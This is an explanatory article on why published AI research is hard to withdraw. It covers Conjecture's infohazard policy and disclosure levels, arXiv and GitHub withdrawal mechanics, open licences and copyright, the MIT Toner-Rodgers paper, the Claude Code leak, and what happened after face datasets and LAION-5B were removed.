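# Withdrawing published AI research: why it is difficult and when a public project should be made private or secret

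## What it means to make public AI research private again

AI researchers publish papers, code, datasets and trained models, and share ideas in talks and forum posts. Sometimes an organisation later decides that it should not have released something, because the work contains an error, breaks a law, helps a competitor or turns out to be dangerous, and tries to withdraw it. By then other people usually have copies, have built on the work, or remember what they read.

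Withdrawal means removing a published item from the place where its owner released it, for any reason. A company might withdraw a model that works well, for example. Redaction means removing all or part of an item because someone judges its content harmful. A retraction is a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published work, usually because of error or misconduct. The text often stays online.

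People in AI safety would want to redact infohazards, meaning true information whose spread can cause harm. They worry most about research that would help someone build very powerful AI sooner. The clearest written rule for such research once it is public is in the *Internal Infohazard Policy* (29 July 2022) of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. The company sorted its research into public, private and secret, and told staff to avoid moving anything from public to private. They could move public work to secret, but only with care and when the information was particularly sensitive.

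### The company and the scope of its policy

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour launched Conjecture in April 2022 to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Conjecture (2022) described itself as a for-profit, venture-backed company, and most of its founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, a collective known for openly releasing language models and datasets. Conjecture chose a more closed default and would publish nothing, including models, until it had reviewed the work internally. The founders had found infohazards awkward to handle in an open community, where a result can spread before anyone has considered whether it should.

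Conjecture also expected the problem to keep coming up. Someone who studies why a model misbehaves may well notice how to make it more capable, and Conjecture was certain this would happen to some of its staff.

Conjecture's policy covers only information that advances the capabilities of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It explicitly excludes embarrassment and damage to reputation. Conjecture gave five examples of what it would presume to be infohazardous. Three involve leaking code that trains neural networks faster, a new technique that does so, or a theory that leads to such techniques. The other two are less obvious. They involve letting outsiders learn that Conjecture uses, or is even interested in, a training technique that has already been published. A published technique may go unnoticed among thousands of papers,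 and a serious lab's interest in it draws other people's attention to it. This harm is called an attention hazard, and it matters a good deal for withdrawals because removing a paper also shows interest in it.

Conjecture wrote the policy to prevent leaks, especially accidental ones, and left defence against spies to later policies. It also did not apply the rules retroactively.

Leahy led Conjecture until 2026. In March of that year he announced that the company was closing down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI. The policy was still on Conjecture's website in August 2026, under its original date. Conjecture had planned to review it every quarter and to rewrite the clause on assigning levels after some months of trial, but the published text still contains the promise to return to that clause. The policy is therefore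 good evidence of what rules a careful group, with comments from several well-known alignment researchers, thought were right, but hardly any evidence of how those rules worked in practice.

### Three levels of disclosure

*Secret* information goes only to specific people. Each secret project has an access document that lists by name everyone who knows about it, inside or outside the company, along with any details the members have agreed they may share more widely. Everything else about the project stays inside the group.

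*Private* information goes to what Conjecture called a "fuzzy group", such as the whole company, or the company plus another named lab. Like secret information, it has an access document, but the document lists groups instead of individuals. Conjecture regarded this vagueness as a necessary evil, because nobody has time to log every conversation between collaborators, and advised staff to use the category sparingly.

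*Public* information goes to everyone. Research forum posts and public chat channels count as public. Conjecture added that public is a matter of degree in practice, since anyone can read a technical forum post but it isn't a press release. It said staff should still use discretion about how prominently they discuss public work.

These levels apply to repositories (the folders that hold a project's code and its history), projects and ideas. Conjecture preferred to classify whole repositories and projects, because a few large secrets are easier to track than many small ones, though this also makes some harmless material secret. Conjecture admitted that ideas are very difficult to track, and suggested classifying them as part of a repository or project wherever possible.

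One person, the infohazard coordinator, has access to every secret and private project. At Conjecture this was Leahy, the chief executive, with a line of succession in place. The coordinator settles doubtful cases and helps set standards. He also has an overview of all the company's work, which is useful to whoever sets its strategy.

### The rules for changing level

Anyone at Conjecture could propose moving a project from one level to another. What happened next depended on the direction.

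| Change | Who has to agree | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Secret to private | Every member of the project, and the coordinator | None beyond the agreement |
| Private to public | Every member of the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders | The members must consult the outsiders before release |
| Public to private | No procedure | "Avoid this" |
| Public or private to secret | The coordinator and, in most cases, the project lead | Only for particularly sensitive information; the proposer carries the burden of proof |

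Conjecture was considering alignment researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as outside reviewers, though none had yet confirmed. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a shorter version of the rules, omits these names but still requires outside reviewers.

The advice against moving work from public to private rests on two claims. The first is that redacting public information is difficult. The second is that work dangerous enough to justify that difficulty should be secret rather than private, because a loosely defined group is not secure enough to hold it. This seems right if danger is the reason for the move, but a company that wanted to take back a dataset for privacy reasons might find "private" sufficient.

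The burden of proof changes sides during a project's life. At the start, anyone may ask the coordinator to make a new project secret, and the default answer is yes; if Leahy wanted to refuse, he had to show that the matter was too complicated to accept on the spot. Conjecture went further and said that any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should begin as secret. Once a project is running as public or private, the person who wants to make it secret has to make the case. If the coordinator agrees, and in most cases the project lead as well, the project goes through the same steps as a new one. The two of them write down what information it covers, in what forms that information already exists, and who knows about it and who should. They then draw up an access document and move the written material into a folder that only the listed people can open. (Conjecture also allowed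 for leaving the public project alone and splitting off a secret one for the risky experiments.)

If the project used to be private, someone also contacts everybody who has access, where feasible, tells them that the level has changed, asks them to read the policy and adds them to the list. Conjecture wrote no such step for a project that used to be public, and it's hard to see what the step could have been. A secret project has a list of the people who know about it and a private one has at least the names of groups, but most readers of a public project are strangers to its authors.

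### Why tightening does less than loosening

Moving a project to a more restricted level requires fewer approvals than loosening its restrictions, but it achieves less. Restrictions can be loosened at any time if many people consent, and once the work is published it is fully public. Tightening them affects only what the organisation still controls: its own servers and accounts, its own staff, and the work it has not yet done.

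Under the heading "No take-back-sies", Conjecture wrote, "Once public information has been shared, we cannot take it back." Staff could still reclassify the information as secret, but they had to assume that anything already shared would stay public. The strict conditions for going public follow from this, since an organisation has good reason to be slow in making a decision it can't reverse.

A policy can allow a public project to become secret, even while assuming that nothing published can be taken back, if the new label mainly covers future work. Staff stop publishing follow-up results, answering technical questions, and showing outsiders that the lab is still interested in the technique. Someone who has the old paper keeps it, but doesn't get the improved version or learn that the method worked on a larger model. This protects a lot if the public work was a half-formed idea with most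 of its experiments still to run, but very little if it was a finished tool.

Making public research private also makes two parts of Conjecture's advice hard to follow together, a problem Conjecture did not discuss. It wanted staff to be honest about secrecy in general. If asked directly, they should say that they follow an infohazard policy that hides things, and explain why. It also advised them to avoid implying that a particular infohazard exists. Staff can do both when the work was never public, because few people know what to ask about. But people do know to ask about a repository that vanished last week, and an honest answer tells them roughly where the dangerous material is. Conjecture did warn staff to be careful about the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide information makes more people aware of it.

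### The arithmetic of keeping a secret

Conjecture justified its small circles with a short calculation. Suppose that each person who knows the company's secrets keeps all of them with probability *p*, and that people's behaviour is independent. The probability that *n* people all keep them is then

$$P = p^n$$

If 30 people know a secret and each independently has a 99% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them keep it is 74%. That falls to 21% if each person is 95% reliable, and to 4% if each is 90% reliable. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with everyone in the company will leak.

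When *p* is 99%, that conclusion doesn't quite follow, since the secret would hold about three times in four. The same document makes two other points that lower *p* and so strengthen the case. A secret is harder to keep for ten years than for a month, and harder to keep when there are many others to remember. However, assuming that people leak independently probably makes the estimate too pessimistic. Colleagues who have had the same training, signed the same nondisclosure agreement and face dismissal for a deliberate leak will tend to be reliable or careless together. For the same individual reliability, that raises the chance that nobody talks.

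A project that was once public is much harder to keep secret, partly because *n* is larger and unknown. Even with *p* at a generous 99%, the formula gives a 50% chance of keeping the secret with 69 people and about 5% with 300, and an ordinary paper can easily have 300 readers. Readers of a public paper are also far less than 99% likely to keep it secret. They never agreed to do so, and the author can't dismiss them. Many will have already passed the work on, as people properly do with published research. Conjecture wanted staff to share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible because writing leaves traces, and a published paper leaves more traces than almost any other kind of writing.

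The formula gives the chance that *nobody* leaks, which is close to zero for work that was ever public, whatever the owner does. An organisation considering withdrawal may have a more modest aim, such as fewer new readers next year than there would otherwise have been. The formula can't show whether the organisation can achieve that.

### Objections from early readers

Readers who commented on the forum copy of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* mostly welcomed it, and several asked for changes. The longest reply came from someone at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong. This commenter disliked the rule that every member must agree before a secret becomes private, because consensus is slow, and wanted one person to own the decision, perhaps with some number of colleagues able to block it. The commenter thought consulting outsiders was even worse, because it can take months when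 everyone expects it to take days, and suggested recruiting reviewers in advance and having them promise an answer within, say, a month.

The same reader worried that if Leahy alone knew all the secrets, he would have nobody to think through the company's whole strategy with, and argued that at least two people should know everything. The reader also worried that a coordinator who was busy elsewhere would hold up every project that needed his permission, and suggested some deadlines: a same-day answer on whether a colleague may share something private, two days on adding a person to a secret project, and five working days for a first view on changing a project's level.

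Another reader found it odd that, because every member of a secret project has a veto, secrecy becomes harder to relax as more people learn the secret, while in a very small group one or two people decide for the whole company. A third reader asked for a report after six months, and noted that Conjecture might struggle to write one without leaking something.

These points are fair, but nearly all of them concern releasing information or sharing it inside a circle. Nobody disputed the rule against moving work from public to private. Delay arguably matters more when public work needs to be made private. A researcher who wants to show a colleague some results can wait five working days, but that is a long time to leave a dangerous repository online while people download it. It helps that the policy requires only one or two people to agree to a withdrawal, the coordinator and in most cases the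 project lead.

### What people publish, and why they withdraw it

Taking back a project usually means taking back several things, which people use and reuse in different ways. A *paper* is text, and someone who has read it carefully may not need it again. *Code* is text that also runs, so other programmers copy it into their own work. A *dataset* is a collection of examples for training or testing models, and people cut it up, extend it and redistribute the result. A dataset, model or program built from released material is called a derivative. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the file can run and modify the model without asking permission. An *idea* has no file to delete. A lab that has released a paper and its code can delete only the code, but it is then relying on readers being unable or unwilling to write the program again.

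The reasons for withdrawal differ as much as the objects do, and each sets its own standard of success:

- *Error.* The owner wants people to stop relying on the work. Surviving copies do little harm as long as readers learn about the mistake, so publicity helps.
- *Privacy or law.* The owner wants to stop distributing material that it has no right to distribute, or that exposes people. Removing its own copy may be enough to satisfy the law, even if other copies survive and go on exposing the same people.
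- *Commercial advantage.* The owner wants competitors to have a harder time. A delay of some months can be worth having.
- *Danger.* The owner wants to keep the material from anyone who could do serious harm with it. One surviving copy in the wrong place may defeat the purpose, and publicity makes things worse.

Outsiders often can't tell why research was made private. For example, code that trains networks faster is an infohazard by Conjecture's own definition, but it is also an asset for any firm that sells AI products. The company's policy doesn't cover reputation, but a sincere safety decision and a commercial one would still have looked much the same to outsiders.

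Most of the evidence about what happens after a withdrawal comes from cases of the first three kinds. Owners withdrew papers because they were wrong and datasets because of privacy or copyright, and researchers could count what remained. Withdrawals on grounds of danger are rarer, and successful ones leave little to study because few people ever learn what disappeared. The evidence from the other cases could make withdrawing dangerous research look either harder or easier than it is. An owner who deletes a flawed dataset seldom looks for copies, and a determined effort might have removed more of them. But hardly anyone else looks for a flawed dataset either, whereas a model or method with a reputation for being dangerous will attract people who want it for that reason.

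## Papers and code: archives, version histories and licences

Most AI researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, often before peer review. An author can delete a submission only until arXiv announces it. After that, the author can replace or withdraw the paper, but neither removes the text already made public.

### What arXiv does with a withdrawn paper

Withdrawing a paper from arXiv adds a new version, which readers see first. According to arXiv's help page *Withdrawing an article*, this version shows who withdrew the paper and why, and has no PDF to download. The earlier versions stay in the submission history with their full text, under a banner about the withdrawal.

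Each paper has a permanent identifier, and each version has its own number, added to the end. A citation that uses the plain identifier leads to the latest version, which for a withdrawn paper is the withdrawal notice, but a citation that includes a version number still leads to that version.

arXiv keeps everything on purpose. Its page *Submission Version Availability* describes each public version as a permanent part of the scientific record that "may not be removed". Old versions help with peer review and with settling who had a result first. But an archive can prove that someone had a result only by keeping the result, which is no help to an author who wants it gone.

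arXiv will consider removing a paper if the person who submitted it had no legal right to license it, and it reserves the right to remove or redact anything that breaks its policies or the law. A lab whose employee posted a paper without permission might therefore have a stronger case for removal than a lab that approved the posting and later regretted it. arXiv's pages on withdrawal don't mention dangerous content, so a lab that wanted a paper removed for that reason would depend on arXiv's discretion.

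An author who withdraws a paper from arXiv must also give a specific reason, which arXiv displays to readers. Some reasons aren't acceptable, such as that a journal has published the paper or that the author has updated it. This suits an author who is correcting an error. But a lab that withdrew a paper because it was dangerous would have to break Conjecture's advice not to hint at particular infohazards, since its explanation would appear on a page that links to the full text. arXiv might reject a vague reason, and a made-up one would be dishonest.

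A withdrawal doesn't always attract suspicion, because many are routine. For instance, authors who merge two short papers into one withdraw the leftover paper and point readers to the combined version. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers, and one more could easily pass unnoticed among so many. However, their dataset includes authors' comments explaining their withdrawals, so anyone curious about withdrawn research can search thousands of cases at once.

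Other archives handle withdrawals differently. bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) explains that the biology archive bioRxiv and its medical counterpart medRxiv also keep the original manuscript online, but stamp a "Withdrawn" watermark on the PDFs of all earlier versions. Since August 2023 they have also added the word to the start of the title in the data that search engines and indexes receive. The *SSRN Retraction and Removal Policy* allows SSRN, an archive used mainly by social scientists, to take down a preprint's PDF and even its abstract if a journal retracts the published article, leaving only a notice and a link to the journal's explanation. Archives can therefore remove papers, and arXiv keeps them permanently because of a policy that authors accept when they submit.

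### MIT's attempt to withdraw a student's paper

In 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to get a well-known paper about AI taken out of circulation. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool for discovering materials to 1,018 of its scientists, in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly found 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Toner-Rodgers was a second-year doctoral student in economics at MIT.

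The paper spread quickly for one no journal had published. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal* cited it, and the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for the US Congress, referred to it.

Meanwhile Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists acknowledged in a footnote to the paper, had begun to doubt it and reported their concerns to the university. MIT carried out a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May it announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the paper's data or in the truth of its findings. It could not disclose the review's outcome because of student privacy law.

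Two institutions relied on the paper during the three months between MIT's review and its announcement, before MIT could warn anyone. Stanford's list dates the Congressional Research Service's report to 27 March and the European Central Bank's piece to 1 April. A lab that investigates quietly before withdrawing a dangerous paper faces the same problem, except that the paper's new readers gain a working method instead of a false belief.

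MIT also found that it couldn't withdraw the paper on its own. It understood that only authors could ask arXiv to withdraw a paper, so it directed Toner-Rodgers to do so, but he did not. MIT then asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn, suggesting that it might violate arXiv's code of conduct. The arXiv listing did not change for a few days. A reader of the forum post *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent* objected to the word "retracted" in its title and supposed that arXiv was still waiting for the author.

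arXiv's administrators then acted on their own authority. The paper's second version, dated 20 May 2025, carries a notice that they withdrew it, and has no PDF. An AI lab could end up in MIT's position if the author of a dangerous paper has left the company or has fallen out with it. But MIT had evidence of misconduct to offer, and a lab that merely regrets publishing something true does not.

arXiv's record of the paper's first version still has the whole abstract, including all its findings, and under arXiv's general rule the full text of that version also stays accessible. There may also be copies that arXiv can't withdraw, because the paper was probably circulating somewhere else first. MIT dated the posting to November 2024 and Stanford's list dates the paper to 26 November, but arXiv's record begins in late December.

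Other websites did not all show that the paper had been withdrawn. Cassyni, which hosts seminar recordings, put "(WITHDRAWN)" before the title of Toner-Rodgers's talk and linked to MIT's statement. But in January 2026 the paper's entry on EconPapers, an index of economics research, still showed the full abstract and no warning, even though arXiv's administrators maintain the data for the series that includes it. The suggested citation on IDEAS, a related index, ends "revised May 2025", which could lead readers to think that the author had improved the paper in the month when arXiv withdrew it.

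MIT could accept most of this because it mainly wanted people to stop relying on the findings. Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking publicly because the paper was still influencing discussions about AI and science.

### Copies outside the archive

An abstract stays available after its paper is withdrawn, partly because authors who submit to arXiv give up any copyright in a paper's title, abstract and other descriptive data so that indexes can copy them freely. If the paper presents a new training method, the abstract may well tell a competent engineer what to try.

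Web archives save copies of pages as they find them, and people repost papers on course websites, in shared folders and on forums. The author can ask each of these hosts to delete its copy, if he can find it. He has no such option with the papers that cite his. They describe the method in their own words, often with improvements, and their authors have no reason to withdraw anything. (AI models trained on the text are another matter again.)

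A lab that publishes a paper only on its own website can delete the original, but it gives up that ability when it posts to arXiv. Deleting the original has some value if very few people have read the paper. Once people are citing it, copies elsewhere matter more.

### What happens to forks when a repository disappears

Programmers usually share code on GitHub, a website that hosts repositories. Each repository keeps a history of saved changes, called commits. Deleting a file adds another commit but leaves the file in the history. So if a lab removes a dangerous function from its public code, people can still find it by looking at earlier versions.

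Anyone can also copy a public repository to their own account. GitHub calls the copy a fork. A fork stays connected to the original, but its owner decides who can change it. What happens to it when the original disappears depends on whether the original was public or private, as GitHub's *Forks* sets out:

| What the owner does | What happens to the forks |
|---|---|
| Deletes a private repository | GitHub deletes the private forks too |
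| Deletes a public repository | An active public fork takes over as the main repository of the group |
| Makes a public repository private | The public forks stay public, in a separate group |
| Makes a private repository public | The private forks stay private, in separate groups |

GitHub wants people who have built on a project to keep working without suddenly losing access, whatever the owner's reason for leaving. That promise is sensible for a student whose thesis depends on somebody else's code, but it also means a popular project can continue without its author. The lab that wrote it loses the main repository and any say in what the next version contains.

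Finding every fork may not be enough to withdraw the code. A repository and its forks share their underlying data, and GitHub warns that a commit to one can be accessible from another, even after someone has deleted the fork it came from. Many people also download a repository to their own computers, where neither GitHub nor the owner can delete it.

Private repositories are much easier to control. Their administrators can forbid forking, and if they remove a person's access, GitHub deletes that person's forks. Any copy on the person's computer remains, and GitHub tells the owner to make sure that people delete confidential material.

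(GitHub's "private" is broader than Conjecture's. It covers any repository that is closed to the public, so the code for one of Conjecture's secret projects would sit in a GitHub repository marked private.)

These rules also affect a lab that leaves its existing code public and continues the risky experiments in secret, as Conjecture's policy allowed. The team needs a new private repository with no connection to the public one, because a fork of a public repository is also public and its owner can't change its visibility separately.

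### Why owners can't revoke open licences

An owner who can't delete other people's copies of published AI research usually can't make it illegal to use them either, because the owner has already given permission.

Many companies release code under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. The permission is "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable". The Creative Commons licences, which authors use for papers and datasets, are also irrevocable. Under version 4.0 of the attribution licence, the owner may stop distributing the material at any time, but "doing so will not terminate this Public License". Someone who receives a copy from a third party years later gets the same rights as someone who downloaded it on the first day.

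The owner can still release version 2 of a program under stricter terms, or not release it at all. A user who breaks the licence's conditions, for example by leaving out the authors' names, can also lose permission. But the Creative Commons licence restores that user's rights if the mistake is corrected within 30 days of its discovery, so the condition does little to help an owner who wants the copies removed.

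Every author who posts to arXiv grants it a perpetual and irrevocable licence to include the paper in the archive. Authors also choose whether to give other people broad rights to reuse the paper. An author who chose only arXiv's basic licence can still object if another website republishes the full text without permission, but one who chose a Creative Commons attribution licence has already given that permission.

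### The limits of copyright, trade secrets and export rules

Copyright helps an owner who never granted an open licence. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, the owner can send a takedown notice to a website that hosts an unauthorised copy. The website avoids liability for its user's infringement if it "responds expeditiously to remove, or disable access to, the material". The process is quick and cheap because no judge has to approve the notice.

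A takedown notice is also easy to contest. The user can send a counter-notice, and the website then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court. The owner must also state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and can't honestly do so if the copy is Apache-licensed and the user has followed the licence's conditions. A notice only works on a host that has the copy and complies with American law.

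Copyright gives a lab limited control over published research because it protects how something is written, not the underlying ideas. The US Copyright Act excludes "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". A programmer who reads a paper about a faster way to train neural networks can therefore write her own program to do it without infringing copyright. She would be in a weaker position if she converted the lab's code into another language line by line, because copyright also covers translations. To reproduce a rival's software with less legal risk, companies sometimes have one team study the original and describe what it does, and another team, which has never seen the code, write a new program from the description. A lab worried that its code is dangerous has just as much reason to worry about a new program that does the same thing.

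Trade-secret law protects ideas, but only secret ones. The main federal definition requires the owner to have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must draw its value from "not being generally known". A lab that published its method on purpose meets neither requirement. After an accidental leak, the owner may have a claim for a while, particularly against the leaker or people who knew they were using stolen material, but the claim weakens as the information spreads. The law doesn't protect the owner against someone who works out the same thing independently, even if the secret was perfectly kept.

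The US Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer of sensitive technology and software to other countries. With some exceptions, including one for certain encryption software, they don't apply to unclassified material that has been published, meaning "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". So if a foreign company downloaded an openly published training method, the rules didn't restrict that method, and the lab can't remove the company's copy by deleting the original.

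Unpublished work, such as improved code, failed experiments and the settings that made a method work on a large model, can still be a trade secret, and the export rules can still cover it.

### The Claude Code leak

In spring 2026, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its tool for writing and editing software with its Claude models, and copies appeared on GitHub. Anthropic was in a fairly good position to use copyright against the copies, and it sent takedown notices. GitHub disabled repositories in response but later reinstated some of them. Meanwhile, programmers rewrote the tool in other programming languages.

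This was a leak of product code, which Anthropic had never decided to publish as research. The code was for the program that runs on a user's computer, so it didn't include the model weights. Anthropic hadn't released it under an open licence, so it could truthfully tell GitHub that the copies were unauthorised. A lab that wanted to take back a paper's official code after releasing it under Apache 2.0 couldn't truthfully say the same.

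The reinstatements show why takedowns are imprecise when there are many copies. Forks change after people make them, and repositories with similar names may hold quite different things. An owner in a hurry will be tempted to cover as many repositories as possible in one notice, and some people who did nothing wrong will then lose access.

The rewrites are harder for an owner to deal with because they contain none of the original lines. Whether a rewrite infringes depends on how its author made it, particularly on how much of the original's structure and wording it reproduces, and a court would have to examine each case separately. A company protecting a product may still find it worthwhile to force competitors to rewrite everything, since this takes them time and leaves them with a legal risk.

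## Datasets and model weights: what happened after removal

Removal might work better for datasets and model weights than for papers or code, because the files are usually much bigger and the owner often hosts them in one place. Researchers have checked this for datasets by counting what remained after removal, but the evidence on models comes mostly from individual cases.

### Two withdrawn collections of faces

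MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft dataset for training face recognition systems, held 10 million pictures of 100,000 people, taken from websites. Many were celebrities, but others weren't public figures, as Undark reported in *Limits to Growth* (2021). DukeMTMC contained footage from eight surveillance cameras that researchers ran on Duke University's campus in 2014, and it helped train systems that follow a person from one camera to the next. The people in the footage hadn't consented.

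In 2019 two investigators, Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, published an account of how researchers had gathered these datasets and who was using them. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M that April. Duke's researchers took theirs down around the same time or slightly later; *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) gives the date as 2 June.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, measured what happened next. They listed the derivatives they could find of each dataset, collected the papers that cited the original or a derivative, and read about a fifth of them to see which data the authors had really used. They did the same for a third face dataset that nobody had withdrawn, and read 946 papers in all. This is what they found for the two withdrawn datasets:

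| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Available on two other websites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets with the original images | Five available | Two available |
| Models trained on the dataset | Available in 20 GitHub repositories | None found |
| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

If the sample was representative, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives about 270 times in papers published in 2020, and DukeMTMC or its derivatives about 365 times. Some of them had probably downloaded the data and started work before the removal, since a paper can take a year to appear. The removals didn't end the datasets' use, but they may have reduced it. These counts can't show by how much, because it's unclear how many papers would have used the datasets if they had stayed online.

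The researchers could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, so in a narrow sense the removal worked, yet people used the data more often than they used MS-Celeb-1M. Most of them used derivatives. The most popular was DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped pictures of individual people that its makers seem to have produced automatically from the original and its labels. An earlier post on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, called the removal "only a cosmetic response". It counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC or its derivatives, at least 116 of which used a derivative.

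### Why derivatives outlast the original

People make derivatives because adapting a dataset is cheaper than collecting a new one. Peng and colleagues found 41 derivatives of their three datasets, and 21 of these made a new application possible. Others added labels, such as each person's race or gender. Five were cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M, which had many mistakes, so after Microsoft took the original down, researchers could still find a more accurate version.

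Someone who downloads a face recognition model trained on MS-Celeb-1M gets much of the benefit of the dataset without needing any of its photographs. Peng and colleagues originally found 21 GitHub repositories with such models, and 18 of them had licences that allowed commercial use, although Microsoft had permitted only non-commercial research with the dataset.

Derivatives are also one reason the counts are lower bounds. While reading the papers, the researchers kept finding derivatives that weren't on their list, and they knew of no systematic way to find the rest. They would have missed any paper that cited only an unlisted derivative. They also mostly studied published research, so the figures leave out any company that trained a product on the faces and wrote nothing about it.

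An owner who wants to withdraw a dataset has the same difficulty. Microsoft could have asked the makers of every derivative it knew about to delete their copies, but it had no list of the others. If the data is dangerous rather than embarrassing, the derivatives that matter most may be those whose makers have kept quiet about them.

### Removals without instructions

Removing a dataset can reduce its use by making the data hard to get. Even when copies survive, removal can reduce use if the owner clearly announces that researchers ought to stop using the data, because journals and conferences can then refuse papers that use it.

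Owners often didn't. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, compared six datasets that had run into trouble:

- *MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and HRT Transgender* disappeared from their websites with no explanation there. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that "the research challenge is over", and a lead author of DukeMTMC apologised in Duke's student newspaper.
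- *MegaFace*, another face dataset, went offline with a notice that it had met its goals and was a burden to maintain. This was shortly after *The New York Times* had suggested that it might break a privacy law.
- *Tiny Images*, a collection of 80 million small pictures, had offensive words among its labels. Its authors published a letter in 2020 explaining the problem, and asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies.
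- *ImageNet* stayed online, but its owners removed more than 600,000 images in offensive categories and later blurred many faces.

Only the Tiny Images team told people what to do with the copies they already had. Someone who found the MS-Celeb-1M page empty could reasonably have assumed that Microsoft had finished with the project and wouldn't mind if others carried on. Less than two months after the removal, somebody uploaded the dataset to Academic Torrents, a site for sharing large research files. People were still downloading it from there when *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reviewed 14 well-known datasets of people, 11 of which had gone offline.

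*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes how Papers with Code, a catalogue of datasets, warned on its Tiny Images page that nobody should use the dataset. But CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two very popular test sets built from Tiny Images, remained in use. The authors' letter was clear about Tiny Images itself, but it had not settled whether the objection also applied to these two test sets.

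A lab withdrawing dangerous research would have a harder choice, because a frank letter also draws attention to the material. A bland notice like the one for MegaFace avoids that, but it gives careful users no reason to delete anything. The frank letter seems better if nearly all people with copies are well-meaning and already know what the data can do, and worse if the dangerous use is not obvious.

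### Does removal work slowly?

Counts made about a year after a removal could miss a slower effect, as old links stop working, students choose whatever dataset is easiest to get, and reviewers learn which ones to question.

Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023), in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, looked for software projects that used any of seven withdrawn datasets. On 10 December 2022 they found only four machine learning systems using MS-Celeb-1M, compared with the 21 projects that a Princeton team had found. From this comparison, they concluded that the number of systems using withdrawn datasets was falling.

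That comparison isn't reliable, because Chen and colleagues ran a new search instead of checking which of the 21 repositories were still there. Searching GitHub for the datasets' names turned up only tools for cleaning the data, so they searched Google for each name plus the word "GitHub". The Princeton researchers had looked for models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and a repository can offer such a model without mentioning the dataset anywhere that Google would pick up. The drop from 21 to four might be real, or it might come mostly from the difference between the searches.

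Chen and colleagues also examined the most popular GitHub projects in several areas of computer vision and found 116 that named the datasets they used. Six of them, or about 5%, used a withdrawn dataset. Starting from popular projects gives a better measure of ordinary practice than searching for a dataset's name, but there is no earlier figure to compare this one with.

Even a real decline wouldn't prove that removal caused it. Face recognition researchers had other reasons to drop a dataset from 2016, including the availability of larger and better datasets. Separating the two effects would require following a withdrawn dataset and a similar one that stayed online over the same years. The Princeton team's third dataset offered the start of such a comparison, but the team's data stops too early to answer the question.

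Retracted papers, which researchers have followed for longer, suggest that use can continue for years but is very uneven. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier and found that 53% had been cited a year or more after retraction. One paper received 637 of the 2,210 late citations, while the median paper received one. If withdrawn datasets follow the same pattern, most will soon fall out of use and a few will stay in use for years. An owner is most likely to regret releasing something that turned out to be important, and such a release risks being one of the few that stay in use.

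The same researchers looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers for training language models, and estimated that it contained about one in three. Retraction usually leaves a paper's text readable, so this doesn't mean that anyone evaded a removal. But such collections are another place where copies can end up, and their builders gather millions of papers without consulting the authors.

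### LAION-5B, a dataset made of links

In March 2022, the German nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. The dataset did not include the images themselves, so anyone training a model on them had to download them from the original websites.

In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that some of the web addresses in LAION-5B led to child sexual abuse material. LAION took the dataset offline. It then checked the links against lists from child-protection organisations, removed 2,236 of them, and released the cleaned version as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024.

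The dataset was a list of links, so either LAION or the website hosting a harmful image could act on it. LAION could delete the link from its own copy of the list, but the link would remain in other people's copies. The website could delete the image itself, which was more thorough for new downloads because the link would then stop working in every copy.

Neither kind affected people who had already downloaded the images. That includes everyone who had trained a model on them, such as the developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator that remained available after LAION withdrew the list. The protection is therefore strongest against latecomers. (HRT Transgender, one of the six datasets above, had the same design. Its lead researcher told *The Verge* that it contained only links to YouTube videos, so a video's owner could take it out of the dataset by deleting it from YouTube.)

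A lab that may later regret releasing model weights could keep them on its own server and put only a link in the public repository. People who copy the repository then don't automatically copy the weights. The lab can later switch off the server, and it will know how many people downloaded the file before then.

It is unknown how many people still train on the original LAION-5B. It would be difficult to find out by the Princeton team's method, because academics usually name their datasets in their papers but many of the companies that train large image generators don't disclose theirs. A cleaned replacement probably helped, because people who depended on the dataset could switch to a nearly identical one, an option Microsoft and Duke didn't give their users.

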